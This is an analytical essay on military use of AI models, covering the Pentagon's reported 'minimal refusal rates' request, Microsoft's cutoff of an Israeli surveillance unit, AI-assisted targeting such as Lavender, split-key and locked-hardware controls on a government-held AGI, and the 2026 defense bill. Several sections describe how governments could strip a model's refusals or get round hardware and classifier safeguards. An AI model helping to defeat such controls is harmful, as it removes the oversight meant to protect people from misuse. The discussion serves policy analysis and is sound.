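OpenAI says that its cloud deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need the model on an edge device. This is true of some weapons. A drone that has to keep searching for targets after the enemy jams its radio link must make its decisions on board, and an interceptor with a fraction of a second to react must do the same.

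But the definition that Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over doesn't depend on where the computer is. A model in a data centre could pick a target, decide to attack and launch the strike if it received the images and had a connection to the weapon. The US Air Force has for years flown armed drones over the Middle East by satellite from bases in Nevada, and a delay of a second or two doesn't matter much when the target is a building. Palantir's software can already send an approved target to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The military could remove the human approval without moving the language model out of the data centre.

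A cloud model can also contribute to a weapon that works without it, for instance by helping engineers write an armed drone's onboard software. This is ordinary programming, and a classifier would have trouble distinguishing it from work on a delivery drone.

Keeping the model in the cloud makes some autonomous weapons impractical but leaves others possible. It also means that each request passes through safeguards that OpenAI runs. The real protection therefore depends on how good the classifiers and the contract are. None of this affects weapons uses in which a person gives the final approval, as in Maven.

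### The "minimal refusal rates" document

Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase appears in an updated contract labelled P00003, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In a separate document, signed on February 6, OpenAI appears to agree to an expanded contract with the same label.

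OpenAI denies agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the released document seemed to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the final contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

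Outsiders can't settle whether OpenAI agreed without seeing the final contract. The lawyer may simply have mixed up the files in the first answer. But either way, the Pentagon asked for the language, since OpenAI itself describes it as the department's proposal.

The military can have good reason to ask for a model that rarely refuses. A commercial model may decline to discuss explosives with a bomb disposal team, for example. OpenAI says it is not supplying models with the "guardrails off", and a model could refuse very rarely and still decline the worst requests. But a low refusal rate is a crude target because it counts mistaken and justified refusals alike. A developer that trained hard for it would probably remove some justified refusals along with the mistaken ones.

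### Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance unit

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military are the clearest case of a supplier using its control of servers to stop a military use. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

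Microsoft could do this because the data and services were on its own computers. It didn't need a court order, the customer's consent or a new software version. Anthropic had no comparable power over the copy of Claude in Maven.

But Microsoft's monitoring had not found the surveillance. As recently as May 2025, Microsoft had said an earlier review found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Journalists found the surveillance through people who knew about it. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not get because of its privacy promises to customers. Even in the second review, the company worked from its own business records and did not read the customer's data.

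OpenAI's classifiers are meant to close this gap by checking requests automatically, without an employee having to read them. They might have handled requests to a language model better than Microsoft did, but they would have helped less with storage, where a recording of a phone call is just a large file.

The effect on the surveillance may also have been small. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before the cut-off, and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. Because the customer was foreign, it could not threaten Microsoft with the supply chain laws or the Defense Production Act. An American supplier that cut off services to the Pentagon in wartime would take a much larger risk.

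### When the government owns the weights

A government that holds the weights and the computers can retrain a model to drop its refusals. If it has only licensed the model, it may lack the legal right to do so, which is one reason the Pentagon cares about intellectual property. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the Pentagon needs rights from its contractors to modify and upgrade AI systems, with or without their participation. With those rights and a staff able to use them, the Pentagon would depend much less on a supplier for the next version.

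In a national AGI project, the government would build the model, hold the weights and enforce the rules on itself. A civilian agency could still train the model to refuse weapons work and run classifiers to detect it, which would probably prevent casual misuse by other departments. These safeguards would not stop a president who ordered the agency to remove them. The project's researchers could resign or refuse to comply, much as a supplier can withhold a new version, but they would have less leverage if the AGI could do their work.

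A constraint can bind such a project only if it comes from people the project's leaders can't overrule. A few candidates exist, but most are found only in other fields.

### Split keys and locked hardware

The project could encrypt the weights and divide the key among several institutions, so that no single one could run the model. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a well-established method for doing this in 1979. The key is a number, represented as the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each institution gets a different point on the line. One point is consistent with every possible key, so it reveals nothing about the key. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. To require three institutions, the designer replaces the line with a curve that takes three points to determine. In general, a curve of degree *k* − 1 requires *k* points.

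Organisations already split control in similar ways. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, needs at least three of seven keyholders at a site to activate the hardware that holds its master signing key. American missile crews need two officers to launch, but both answer to the same president, who can order a launch alone. Similarly, a key divided among three executive-branch agencies would guard against a rogue official but do little to constrain the president. To do that, one share would have to go to Congress, a court or another country. For AGI this is still a proposal, since no government is known to hold a leading AI model this way.

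A split key also protects the weights only while they stay encrypted. Once the institutions agree to run the model for medical research, someone with access to the computers could copy the decrypted weights. To prevent this, the chips would have to keep the weights hidden during use. Nvidia's data-centre chips already offer something like this, called confidential computing, which is meant to hide a model from whoever operates the machine and to prove to outsiders what software is running. The protection is weaker against someone who can open the machine, and a government would have the machines in its own building. In October 2025 academic researchers described an attack, TEE.fail, that extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's versions of confidential computing with less than $1,000 of equipment.

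A stricter version is hardware that runs only approved models. Phones and game consoles already refuse software without the manufacturer's digital signature, but for AI chips this is still a proposal. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that chipmakers could build such controls partly from features their chips already have. The controls were meant to let the US government limit what others do with exported chips. Using them to restrict the government itself raises the question of who would hold the key that signs approved models.

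The FBI's dispute with Apple suggests how a government might get past a technical restriction. In 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The phone would run only software signed with Apple's key. Apple fought the order, but before a higher court could decide whether the government had the power to compel it, an outside party found another way into the phone and the FBI dropped the case. A national project would have far more money and skill for getting around a restriction than the FBI devoted to one phone, and more reason to demand the key.

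A technical restriction of this kind would still make a switch to military use slower and harder to hide. Removing it would take specialists and probably a written order, and any of the people involved could object or tell someone.

### Inspectors and courts

Some government activities are subject to independent inspection. Inspectors general investigate American agencies, including the Pentagon, from within and report to Congress. Their independence proved fragile in January 2025, when Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals of eight who had sued were unlawful, but did not reinstate them. International inspectors, whom a president can't dismiss, check nuclear material in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. Nobody has comparable powers to inspect how a government uses an AI model.

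Courts can also act against the Pentagon, even during a war, as Judge Lin's ruling shows. But the D.C. Circuit left the larger judgment to the executive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the technology's risks.

Judge Lin also relied on a supplier separate from the government. The Pentagon's record contained nothing about whether Anthropic could access a deployed model. She learned how Claude works on classified networks because Anthropic employed someone who knew and was free to testify. In a national project, everyone with that knowledge would work for the government or under its secrecy rules.

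Someone would also have to be entitled to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted, or was about to intercept, their communications. People who suspected that a secret AGI was reading their messages would face the same obstacle. Congress could reduce it by writing the division of keys into law and giving each keyholder access to the project's records and the right to sue. The president could not then cancel the arrangement by order, although a court might still hesitate to enforce it during a war.

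## Where to draw lines between weapons, intelligence and support uses

A contract or a classifier can only stop a use that somebody has defined. Anthropic and OpenAI both sold to the military while trying to exclude a few uses, so each had to define the line between permitted and prohibited military uses. Legislators face the same problem if they want to let an army use AI to translate documents but restrict how it uses AI to kill.

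### One strike in six steps

Suppose an army runs one general-purpose model on a classified network and uses it like this:

1. The model translates a phone call that the army intercepted abroad. A man says "the delivery" will reach his brother's house on Thursday.
2. It compares the number and the voice with other calls and links them to a named person.
3. It proposes him as a target, because he often calls two known fighters.
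4. It ranks him fourth on a list of sixty, by importance and by how easily aircraft can reach him.
5. It drafts a strike order with a time, a place and a munition. A commander approves the order and a pilot fires.
6. It examines images of the house and reports that the man is probably dead. The report goes into the data for the next list.

Steps 1 and 2 are intelligence use. Steps 3 to 5 direct force, so they are weapons use, although drafting an order is also the kind of office work GenAI.mil is meant for. Step 6 is intelligence use again, but the next strike depends on it.

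Mistakes carry over from step to step. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time at each of the first three steps, and its mistakes are independent, about 14 per cent of the people it proposes are there because of at least one mistake.

People have proposed four kinds of line, and each can fall in very different places on this example:

| Line | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
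| Function: is it a weapon? | Only the missile counts | Step 3, where the model proposes a target |
| Human role: who approves? | No step crosses it, because a commander approves | Step 3, if nobody examines the evidence |
| Person affected: citizen or foreigner? | No step crosses it, if the man is a foreigner abroad | Step 1, if the other caller is a citizen |
| Effect: lethal or not? | Only the missile counts | Step 1, because the translation contributes to a death |

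### Weapon or not

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

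If an operator selects the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. This holds even when software finds possible targets, points them out to the operator and prioritizes the selected ones. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. The model in the example runs on a server and a commander chooses from its list, so it is either outside the directive or part of a semi-autonomous weapon, and in both cases it would not need the senior review.

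That is a sensible way to regulate a missile that finds its own targets, but it does little about a model that selects which names a commander sees. There is also no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, which is why *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions.

A legislator could move the line back to step 3 and treat any software that proposes targets as part of a weapon, but that would still leave out work that looks like pure support and can affect who is killed. The strike on the girls' school in Minab apparently resulted from an old entry in a database of buildings, and keeping such records current is about as far from a weapon as military work gets. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) quotes the technology scholar Kevin Baker,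 who blames the people who failed to update the database and those who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

The European Union avoided the problem by excluding from its AI Act any system supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. All six steps therefore fall outside the Act. A company that sells the same model to hospitals still has to follow the Act for that business. The EU's stated reasons are that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is the better framework for lethal force. The exclusion is fairly easy to apply because a regulator needs to know only the system's purpose, not what it does at each step. But it only limits what the regulator oversees, and doesn't distinguish translation from targeting within military use.

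The UN General Assembly took the opposite approach in Resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. It also asks governments for their views on military AI, specifically in areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Those areas would include all six steps of the example. The resolution isn't binding and doesn't specify where to draw a line, but a large majority of states voted for a text that treats the work that comes before firing a weapon as a subject in itself.

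### Who approves

Anthropic based its main line on the role humans play, and moved it over time. In June 2024 the company published an exception to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on designing or using weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. Its later policy for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations, and by the end of the negotiations only the two disputed limits remained.

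In the example, a commander decides whether to fire the missile, so the limit on lethal autonomous warfare permits all six steps. The army would cross that limit only if it removed the commander. Anthropic never tried to keep Claude out of targeting in general, and its dispute with the Pentagon was narrower than much of the coverage suggested.

The Congressional Research Service explains that "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09 means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who reads the transcripts for an hour exercises judgment, but one who glances at a name and a score might claim to as well. So how much an approval rule protects anyone depends on what the approver can see and how long they have.

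In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked at the Pentagon, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to it, those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the over-trust levelled off among those who knew the most. The subjects were members of the public and nobody's life was at stake, so the result suggests only that training matters.

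### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known evidence about quick approvals comes from Gaza. In November 2023 and April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described two Israeli systems in +972 Magazine and Local Call. The Gospel recommends buildings to strike, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Neither is a general-purpose model. According to Abraham, Lavender was trained on data about known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Lavender corresponds to steps 2 to 4 of the example.

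Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. The army approved broad use of its lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the system about 90 per cent accurate. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been wrongly marked, though not everyone marked was attacked. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was a man.

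The Israeli military denied to The Guardian that it uses AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and not a list of people the military may attack. It also said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the definitions in international law and in its own rules.

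The officers are anonymous, and no outsider has examined the software or the approval records. The Guardian also published their accounts, but it got them from Abraham, so its story is not independent confirmation. Still, some of the evidence comes from the Israeli military itself. The Guardian found a video of a 2023 talk in which an officer from Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, described starting with known members of a group, scoring other people by how closely they resembled those members, and ranking the results. He said the unit had used the method to find Hamas members in 2021. His account is hard to reconcile with the denial, although he also stressed that people made the decisions.

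The Israeli military has been much more open about the Gospel, and in November 2023 it advertised the system on its website as a way to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that one system generated 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza. Most accounts take that system to be the Gospel.

It is well established that software exists that proposes targets at great speed. The reports of 20-second checks are credible but rest on a few people's testimony. Even by the military's account, software it calls a database helps determine which people an analyst considers, and a busy analyst will never look at most of the others. This kind of "decision support" shapes lethal decisions even when a person makes every one of them.

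### Citizens and foreigners

Anthropic's other limit, a ban on mass surveillance, protected only Americans, which follows the general pattern of American law. The man in the example is a foreigner abroad, so the ban does not protect him at any step.

A rule against using AI to surveil Americans may protect an American who talks to a foreigner under surveillance, if anyone can tell that the speaker is American. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant, and they inevitably collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. A model that translates intercepted calls in bulk processes the speech of both groups, and an agency often learns a speaker's nationality only by analysing the call.

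The texts also differ in whom they protect. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, covers people "reasonably believed to be in the United States". That wording protects a Canadian student in Chicago but not an American tourist in Paris. Anthropic's limit referred to Americans. The bill's ban on monitoring people without a warrant also exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law", so it is unclear how much the ban adds to existing law.

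### Lethal or not

Cyber operations are the hardest case for a line based on effect. Anthropic allowed offensive ones, and Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities. The Coons-Reed bill is a little stricter, exempting only those that officials "reasonably" judge to be non-lethal. But an attack on a power station can kill hospital patients, and the attacker may not know in advance which buildings have working generators.

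The effect is also often undecided while the model is working. Suppose the commander in the example reads the order and decides to cut off the man's phone instead of bombing the house. The operation is now non-lethal, but the model did the same work in steps 1 to 4, so a classifier checking those requests could not have distinguished the two cases.

This line is clearest for a few extreme acts. Launching a nuclear weapon is one event with a known effect, so a ban on letting AI make the launch decision needs little interpretation. But that ban doesn't cover the steps before launch. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed also banning AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, but the Senate Armed Services Committee left that out of its own text.

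### The 2026 defense bill

The committee wrote its rules into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets policy for the Pentagon. Several Democratic senators had introduced competing bills in the preceding weeks, and the committee's text mostly follows the one from Coons and Reed. It also includes much of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

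Kelly's amendment was partly an attempt to get ahead of the White House. On June 5 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI quickly and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. A statute would take precedence over the updated directive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that the amendment would block the Pentagon from eliminating people from the kill chain.

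*Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate committee's version of the defense bill, has weaker wording than that. It sets a Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, with appropriate human oversight. Commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A designer could argue that supervision isn't appropriate for a drone built to work without a radio link, which is the case that worries people most.

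The bill also tries to explain "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the two levels it defines are levels of danger. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and Level 2 covers those that pose moderate or high risk. The definitions don't specify how much judgment a person has to exercise at either level.

For AI that isn't a weapon, the levels depend even less on the risk to people it might help to kill. An AI capability reaches Level 2 if it uses certain private data or if its failure would severely affect the Pentagon's ability to carry out the mission. A model that put an innocent man on a target list might not qualify, because the mission as a whole could still succeed. The Coons-Reed bill also exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it is unclear whether its reviews would cover that model.

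That bill would also make each review valid for three years and extend it to any "substantially similar variant". This works for missiles, which change slowly. But the Pentagon wants each new language model within 30 days of release, and someone would have to decide whether each is a variant of the previous model or a different system.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) lists three bans in the committee's draft: on launching nuclear weapons with AI, on applying lethal force without appropriate human judgment, and on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. The last two resemble the limits that Anthropic lost its Pentagon business over, but the word "appropriate" makes the ban on lethal force vague. The Arms Control Association finds the committee's protections against surveillance less specific than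 those in the rival Democratic bills.

The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Kelly voted against it despite the amendment, because of its cost and the war with Iran. On July 23 the Senate withdrew a motion to take it up (BillTrack50, 2026). The House had passed its own version by the end of that month, Ioanes (2026) reported in *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*. That version requires updates to the Pentagon's policy on AI and autonomous weapons.

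The two chambers still had no common text in the autumn. In mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with the committee's draft. A week later the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong limits. There is no sign that the bill had become law by early December. Congress often finishes it that month, and the provisions could change or disappear in the final negotiations. If this Congress doesn't finish before its term ends in early January 2027, the next one has to start over with a new bill.

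### What an outsider could check

An outsider here is anyone who doesn't answer to the military using the model, such as the supplier, a judge, a journalist or another government. Some facts are within their reach. A supplier knows whether it has a contract with an army and whether the model runs on its own servers. Journalists can count the dead after a strike. The finer lines need evidence that the user holds:

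| Line | What an outsider can see | What only the user can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | Contracts, and sometimes the weapon itself | What a model on a classified network does |
| Human role | Very little, since a crater looks the same either way | Who approved the strike, on what evidence and how quickly |
| Person affected | Published rules and court rulings | Whose messages the model read |
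| Effect | Deaths and damage | Whether the model contributed to them |

Outsiders can therefore check only coarse lines on their own, such as a rule against having any military customers. They can't see any difference between step 2 and step 3 of the example, so they have to trust an army that promises to use a model for intelligence but not for targeting.

The committee's bill would require systems to keep data on how they selected targets and what their operators did, in enough detail for a later review. If the records included times, they would show whether a commander spent an hour or 20 seconds on a name. The committee also wants a central store of failures and near misses. But the clause on records has the same "maximum extent practicable" qualifier, and it doesn't name a reviewer. The Pentagon's testing office would have to confirm that the systems work in realistic conditions, but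 the Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Surveillance law shows that a reviewer with access to records can catch violations. The FBI may search the messages collected under Section 702 only for certain purposes. Justice Department officials reviewed the records of those searches and reported their findings to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had misused the database more than 278,000 times over several years. The public had no way to detect this, but the officials could because the system had logged each search and a law gave judges outside the FBI the power to ask about the searches.

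## Whether the purpose of a program changes the outcome

Outsiders can check very little of what a military does with a model once it has one. A program's purpose could matter earlier, while people are still deciding what to build. Even if every general system has some military ability, an organisation founded for civilian work might build a different system from one founded for defense, and the military might get it later.

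### How a purpose could matter

A purpose could make a difference through at least six decisions:

- What the model learns from. In December 2024 OpenAI and the weapons company Anduril announced a partnership on defenses against drones. Quartz reported that OpenAI's models would learn from Anduril's data on drone threats and operations, which a civilian program would have no reason to collect.
- Which special versions the developer builds. The Pentagon's request for a model that rarely refuses, which Biddle uncovered, is one example.
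- Who works there. Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind in 2023 to help route electricity through the grid more efficiently. She resigned over the company's military contracts in October 2026, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.
- Which problems come first. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that defense-funded laboratories could absorb university programs and draw them away from open-source work.
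- What the program publishes. The same paper warns that military secrecy rules could stop a university laboratory from publishing or working with foreigners.
- How soon the military gets access.

The choice of training data probably matters least for a general-purpose model, because armies mostly want the same skills as civilian customers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the gap between civilian and military uses of modern AI "unusually small". Liguori seems to agree, writing in her resignation letter that AI which helps decarbonise grids belongs to a "fantasy world" and that the general-purpose AI that companies are racing to build is different.

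A model built for civilian purposes may be riskier for a military to use than one built for military purposes. An unnamed DeepMind researcher told Fortune that Google was offering the Pentagon models that nobody had specifically trained or evaluated for weapons or mass surveillance.

### Google's two promises

Google made its first promise privately when it bought DeepMind in 2014. The laboratory's leaders got Google to agree that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes, according to TIME. They hoped an independent ethics board would enforce this, but it met only once. They asked for more autonomy in 2021 but didn't get it, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team.

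By 2024 Google's cloud business was selling DeepMind's technology to governments and militaries, including Israel's defense ministry. That May nearly 200 people, about 5 per cent of DeepMind's staff, signed a letter asking its leaders to cut off military users. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, answered that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, a much narrower commitment than the one from 2014. Google said its Israeli contract was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Nobody seems to have formally cancelled the original promise, but the people who cared about it lost control of the technology.

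The second promise was public and grew out of Google's work on Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month. Google decided not to renew the contract, and on June 7 it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, so the promise did not rule out military customers.

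The pledge lasted six years and eight months. Google removed it on February 4, 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that introduced the new principles, doesn't mention the removal. It gives general reasons for the update: AI has become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, countries are competing to lead in it, and companies in democracies should help support national security. These reasons resemble the capability and rivalry links of the inevitability argument. But Google also had a commercial interest in the change, and a new president had taken office two weeks earlier, so its stated reasons don't establish why it removed the pledge.

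In April 2026 Google gave the Pentagon access to its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had asked the chief executive to refuse, according to SpaceWar's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, explains why the protest failed this time. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that layoffs had weakened the staff and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

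The agreement says Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Fortune that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, reads the contract as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful use. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who spent two months trying to prevent the deal, publicly made the same complaint. He has since left and describes the campaign in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.

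### OpenAI's ban

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the new version dropped the broader ban but still prohibited developing or using weapons. OpenAI first said it wanted to make the policy clearer. It later added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

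The ban was already weak by then. In 2023 OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban, and The Intercept found custom versions of ChatGPT that suggested military staff were using it for paperwork. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of AI, predicted that banning only "weapons" would leave room to support military operations in other ways. OpenAI partnered with Anduril 11 months after the change, made its first large Pentagon agreement after 17 months, and made its classified agreement after 25.

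That order of events fits the view that military use follows policy. However, OpenAI already had the DARPA project in mind when it explained the change, so it may have changed the policy because it wanted military work. A company can easily rewrite a purpose stated only in its own usage policy.

### Civil clauses at German universities

Some German promises have lasted much longer. A civil clause commits a university or research institute to work only for civilian and peaceful ends. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), which argues for keeping these clauses, traces the first one to the Technical University of Berlin in 1946. The occupying powers banned military research there because the university had helped develop the V2 rocket. Its senate reaffirmed the commitment in 1991, when no occupying power required it to. By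 2025 more than 70 German institutions had civil clauses, most adopted after long discussions among researchers, students and staff.

Civil clauses have come under pressure since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A Bavarian law of 2024 bans them and pushes universities to cooperate with the army. The same year, the federal research ministry called for closer ties between civilian and military research, and the directors of DESY, a physics laboratory in Hamburg, asked whether the laboratory should still exclude military work. Opponents there started a petition. Some lawyers also argue that a clause can violate the constitutional freedom of research, depending on its wording.

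The clauses may have lasted partly because they did little to hinder the state's military research. Germany had other places to do it, such as institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, which the defense ministry has funded since the 1950s. The clauses became a serious obstacle only when politicians wanted universities to contribute more.

A civil clause also governs only what researchers work on, and anyone, including an army, can read their published results. Altmann and colleagues accept that civil clauses can't stop civilian research from having military relevance. They claim only that the clauses raise the barriers to military work.

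### Delaying or shaping military use

Google's and OpenAI's promises both failed to prevent military use of their models, which is good evidence that a declared purpose can't stop such use for long when the organisation is free to change that purpose. A declared purpose might still delay or shape that use.

Google's 2018 pledge delayed the company's own weapons work. It is much less clear that the pledge delayed the Pentagon, because Palantir took over Maven.

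Google's decisions are better evidence that purpose can shape use. In February 2026, a year after dropping its pledge, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* relays a Bloomberg report that this followed an internal ethics review. Two months after withdrawing, Google signed the classified agreement, so it was willing to supply a general model for nearly any use but not to build that particular weapon. Because a swarm needs a lot of engineering beyond the language model, Google's withdrawal took away skilled labour as well as software, though other companies could still enter the contest.

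### How much a refusal withholds

The effect of a refusal depends on what the military can get instead. A rough way to estimate it is:

*effect of a refusal = quality gap × catch-up time*

The quality gap is the share of the military's tasks that the refusing developer's model can do and the best available alternative can't. The catch-up time is how long the alternative takes to close that gap. With some invented numbers:

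| | Several near-equal suppliers | One leading project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality gap | 5 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Catch-up time | 3 months | 24 months |
| Effect | 0.15 months, or about 5 days | 12 months |

The military loses the equivalent of five days without any help from the leading model in the first case, and a year in the second. If the gap closes steadily instead of all at once, both losses fall by half, but the second is still 80 times the first.

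The American market in 2026 looked much more like the first column. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's refusal. Most of Claude's classified work moved to other models within months. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that open-weight models already match commercial ones for most tasks, in which case even a refusal by every company would have little effect. This overstates the case, since British government tests in 2025 still found open-weight models behind in cyber ability, though only by months.

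Each company that refuses to sell to the Pentagon leaves it with fewer alternatives, so the next refusal matters more. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all joined Anthropic in refusing, the Pentagon would have had to rely on weaker suppliers and open-weight models. Once OpenAI and xAI had signed, Google's refusal would have made much less difference, which may be another reason the company's employees had so little leverage.

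In its 2018 principles, Google similarly said it would consider whether a technology was "unique or more generally available" when deciding what to supply. This is sensible for one company deciding alone. But if every comparable supplier reasons this way, each can justify selling because the others would, even if together they could have withheld a great deal.

The estimate suggests that purpose could matter far more in a single leading project than the recent commercial cases imply. But the more a refusal would withhold from a state, the more the state gains by overriding it, so the state also has much more reason to override a refusal by a single leading project. Suppose a refusal has a 90 per cent chance of surviving in a competitive market and only a 10 per cent chance in a single leading project. Its expected effect is then about four days in the market and 36 days in the leading project.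 The leading project's refusal would have the smaller expected effect only if its chance of surviving were below about 1 in 90.

The chance could be that low if the government owns the project, because its managers answer to the people who want to override them. The estimate also counts only delay. A year without the best system might matter little in peacetime but a great deal during a war, when a government is least likely to tolerate a refusal.

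### A "CERN for AI"

A project that belonged to several countries would be harder for any one government to override. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its 1950s convention states that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements".

CERN seems to take its separation from military research seriously. In the paper by Altmann and colleagues, the physicist John Ellis recalls that talks with one research group ended abruptly when its members revealed they worked on military lasers. CERN turned down another institute because it worked on ballistic missiles. It does cooperate with some institutes that also do military research, if a fence separates the military group from the one working with CERN. Ellis doesn't name the institutes. He also admits that CERN can't easily monitor each of its roughly 12,000 outside researchers.

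CERN's rule has had a fairly easy test, however, because armies have little use for the Higgs boson. Governments would want AGI much more.

Proposals for an AI version of CERN differ on openness. In 2017 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called in The New York Times for an international one, which could make AI a public good. CERN must publish its results, and Ellis thinks this discourages military partners, who need secrecy. Publishing an AGI's weights would instead help militaries, because any army with enough computers could catch up almost immediately.

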